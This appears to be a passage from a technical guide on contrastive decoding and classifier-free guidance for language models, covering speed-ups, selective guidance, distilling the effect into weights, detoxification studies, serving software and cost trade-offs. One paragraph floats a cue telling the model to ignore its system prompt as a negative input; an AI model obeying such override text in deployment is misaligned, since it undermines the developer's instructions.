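Yuan and colleagues report a speed-up of 3.32 times on grade-school maths, with accuracy rising from 64.2% to 64.9%. They calculated the speed-up from the measured acceptance rate and an assumed time ratio of 0.05, rather than timing a working system. They warn that switching between two models can take long enough to make decoding slower overall.

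The method works because both models agree on most tokens, which are easy, and the contrast changes the harder ones. A strong contrast would lead to more rejected drafts and a smaller speedup. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) can't use this method directly because its negative distribution comes from the large model.

### Guiding only some steps

Skipping the contrast at most tokens saves time but not arithmetic if the contrast resumes later, because the negative input must include the whole reply so far. If the software skips the contrast for 50 tokens and then needs it again, the model must first process those 50 tokens with the negative input. It can do so in one pass, which takes less time than processing them one by one. Stopping the contrast for good saves arithmetic too, as in SafeDecoding, which steers only the first two tokens.

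*Less is More* points out that selective guidance still needs two key-value caches. Its method avoids the second by reusing the cache of the ordinary input. At each uncertain token, the method temporarily adds the cue "OUTPUT ERROR" to the end of the text and uses the resulting predictions as the negative distribution. With a three-token cue, this adds about 30% more arithmetic when the method guides one step in ten, and about 3% when it guides one in a hundred.

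This saving means that the contrast no longer isolates the system prompt's effect, because both inputs now contain the same prompt. *Less is More* notes that developers can adapt the cue to the task. A cue telling the model to ignore its system prompt might restore the intended contrast, but a model trained to resist such messages might not obey it.

### Moving the effect into the weights

A developer can also use contrastive decoding to generate training examples, then fine-tune a model on them. Generating each token takes two passes, or four operations per parameter, and training on it takes six more. With 100 million training tokens and models of equal size, the fine-tuned model makes up for this compute after 500,000 replies of 1,000 tokens, because it needs only one pass per token. The developer can also discard broken or excessive replies before training, which isn't possible when the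 contrastive output goes straight to users.

*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) tested whether new models still benefit from a contrast when they are trained on text generated with it. The models had 100 million parameters, and the original corpus had about 100 million words. The positive distribution came from the best model trained on this corpus, and the negative one from an early version saved after 500 of 8,000 training steps. Contrastive decoding produced another 100 million tokens, and the new models were trained on a mixture of 70% original and 30% generated text.

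| Generated text in the mixture | Average improvement over original text only |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2.96% |
| Ordinary sampling with the plausibility mask | 0.66% |
| Contrast with the plausibility mask | 4.90% |

These improvements are relative and averaged over seven language tests. The mask alone gave almost no benefit, so the contrast must have improved the text. It helped most with tracking objects in a story and with word formation, while ordinary sampling was better for basic grammar. The scores use the best saved version of each model for each test, so a developer could not count on matching them. The experiment measured general language ability, not obedience to an instruction.

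Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, used contrastive decoding to have Qwen2.5-3B rewrite a collection of hate speech so that it kept its meaning but lost its toxicity. The negative model was a smaller model trained on the original hate speech. Their method lowers only the logits of the tokens that the negative model favours most compared with the rewriting model. When the two models disagree strongly, it lowers the logits of more tokens, and by larger amounts.

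They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the rewritten text and measured the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The table covers the kinds of toxicity that were in the training data.

| GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on | Chance of a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.54 | 17.5 |
| Text rewritten with a prompt only | 0.48 | 15.8 |
| Text rewritten with a prompt and the contrast | 0.26 | 15.9 |
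| Text from the full method | 0.18 | 21.5 |

Adding the contrast reduced toxicity far more than the rewriting prompt had, with no loss of fluency. The full method also generates versions at several temperatures and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similar meaning. It lowered toxicity further but made the text less fluent and less varied. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.43 in the original model's text to 0.22.

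The training data left out toxicity towards disabled people, but the full method still reduced the chance of it from 0.40 to 0.19. Steering GPT-2 XL with DExperts during decoding lowered the chance only to 0.36 for this kind of toxicity and to 0.48 for the kinds in the training data. DExperts cut toxicity much more in its original tests, so Shao and colleagues may not have used its best settings.

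The contrast mattered less with a stronger rewriting model. When Shao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite the text, the contrast had almost no effect on toxicity and slightly reduced quality. A developer with access to a strong model should therefore first check whether a prompt alone produces good training examples.

### What inference software supports

CFG for text is easiest to try in Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library. The project page of Sanchez and colleagues shows that it takes a single setting, `guidance_scale=1.5`, which corresponds to α = 0.5. Transformers has since moved to version 5, so developers should check Hugging Face's *Generation* documentation for their release to confirm that it still accepts this setting.

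Software for serving many users is harder to adapt because it usually treats each input as a separate request. CFG has to run two requests in step, combine their logits and add the same token to both, so a custom function with access to only one request's logits isn't enough. The negative request also takes up cache space, which, according to *Less is More*, makes systems such as vLLM, a popular open-source server, less able to handle long texts.

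Image generation has better software support because CFG is standard there. vLLM's *CFG-Parallel* describes a feature that runs the two passes at the same time on separate GPUs, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. The feature is for diffusion models, so a team that wants the same for a text model will probably have to write and maintain some of the code itself.

### Low volume and high volume

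Contrastive decoding is most efficient for trying out many behaviours on a few replies each. Suppose a team wants to test 20 roles for an assistant, with 500 replies per role. At 1,000 tokens per reply, CFG adds 10 million tokens of processing. Fine-tuning a separate model for each role on even 1 million tokens would take six times as much computation and require 20 sets of training data. With CFG, the team can also change a role or its strength immediately.

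By contrast, for a helpdesk that sends 50,000 replies a day with one fixed set of rules, fine-tuning on 100 million tokens saves as much computation in six days as the training used. If the training data costs $5,000 and each operation costs ten times as much in generation as in training, fine-tuning takes about 300 days to pay for itself. It may be worth the money sooner if users try to break the rules, because it beat CFG by the widest margin in that case.

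Fine-tuning can still be a good choice when system prompts change often. Mu and colleagues trained their model to follow system prompts in general, and it did well on prompts it had never seen. A company with hundreds of customers, each with its own prompt, could therefore fine-tune one model for all of them. Contrastive decoding makes more sense when the company can't train the model, when customers need to adjust its strength themselves, or when the behaviour is needed only briefly.

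Developers can also use contrastive decoding before fine-tuning. They can start with a better prompt, which adds almost no compute and sometimes makes contrastive decoding unnecessary. If that isn't enough, generating a few thousand replies with contrastive decoding can show which strength works and what side effects it has. Once usage is high enough to justify fine-tuning, the best of those replies can become the first training examples.
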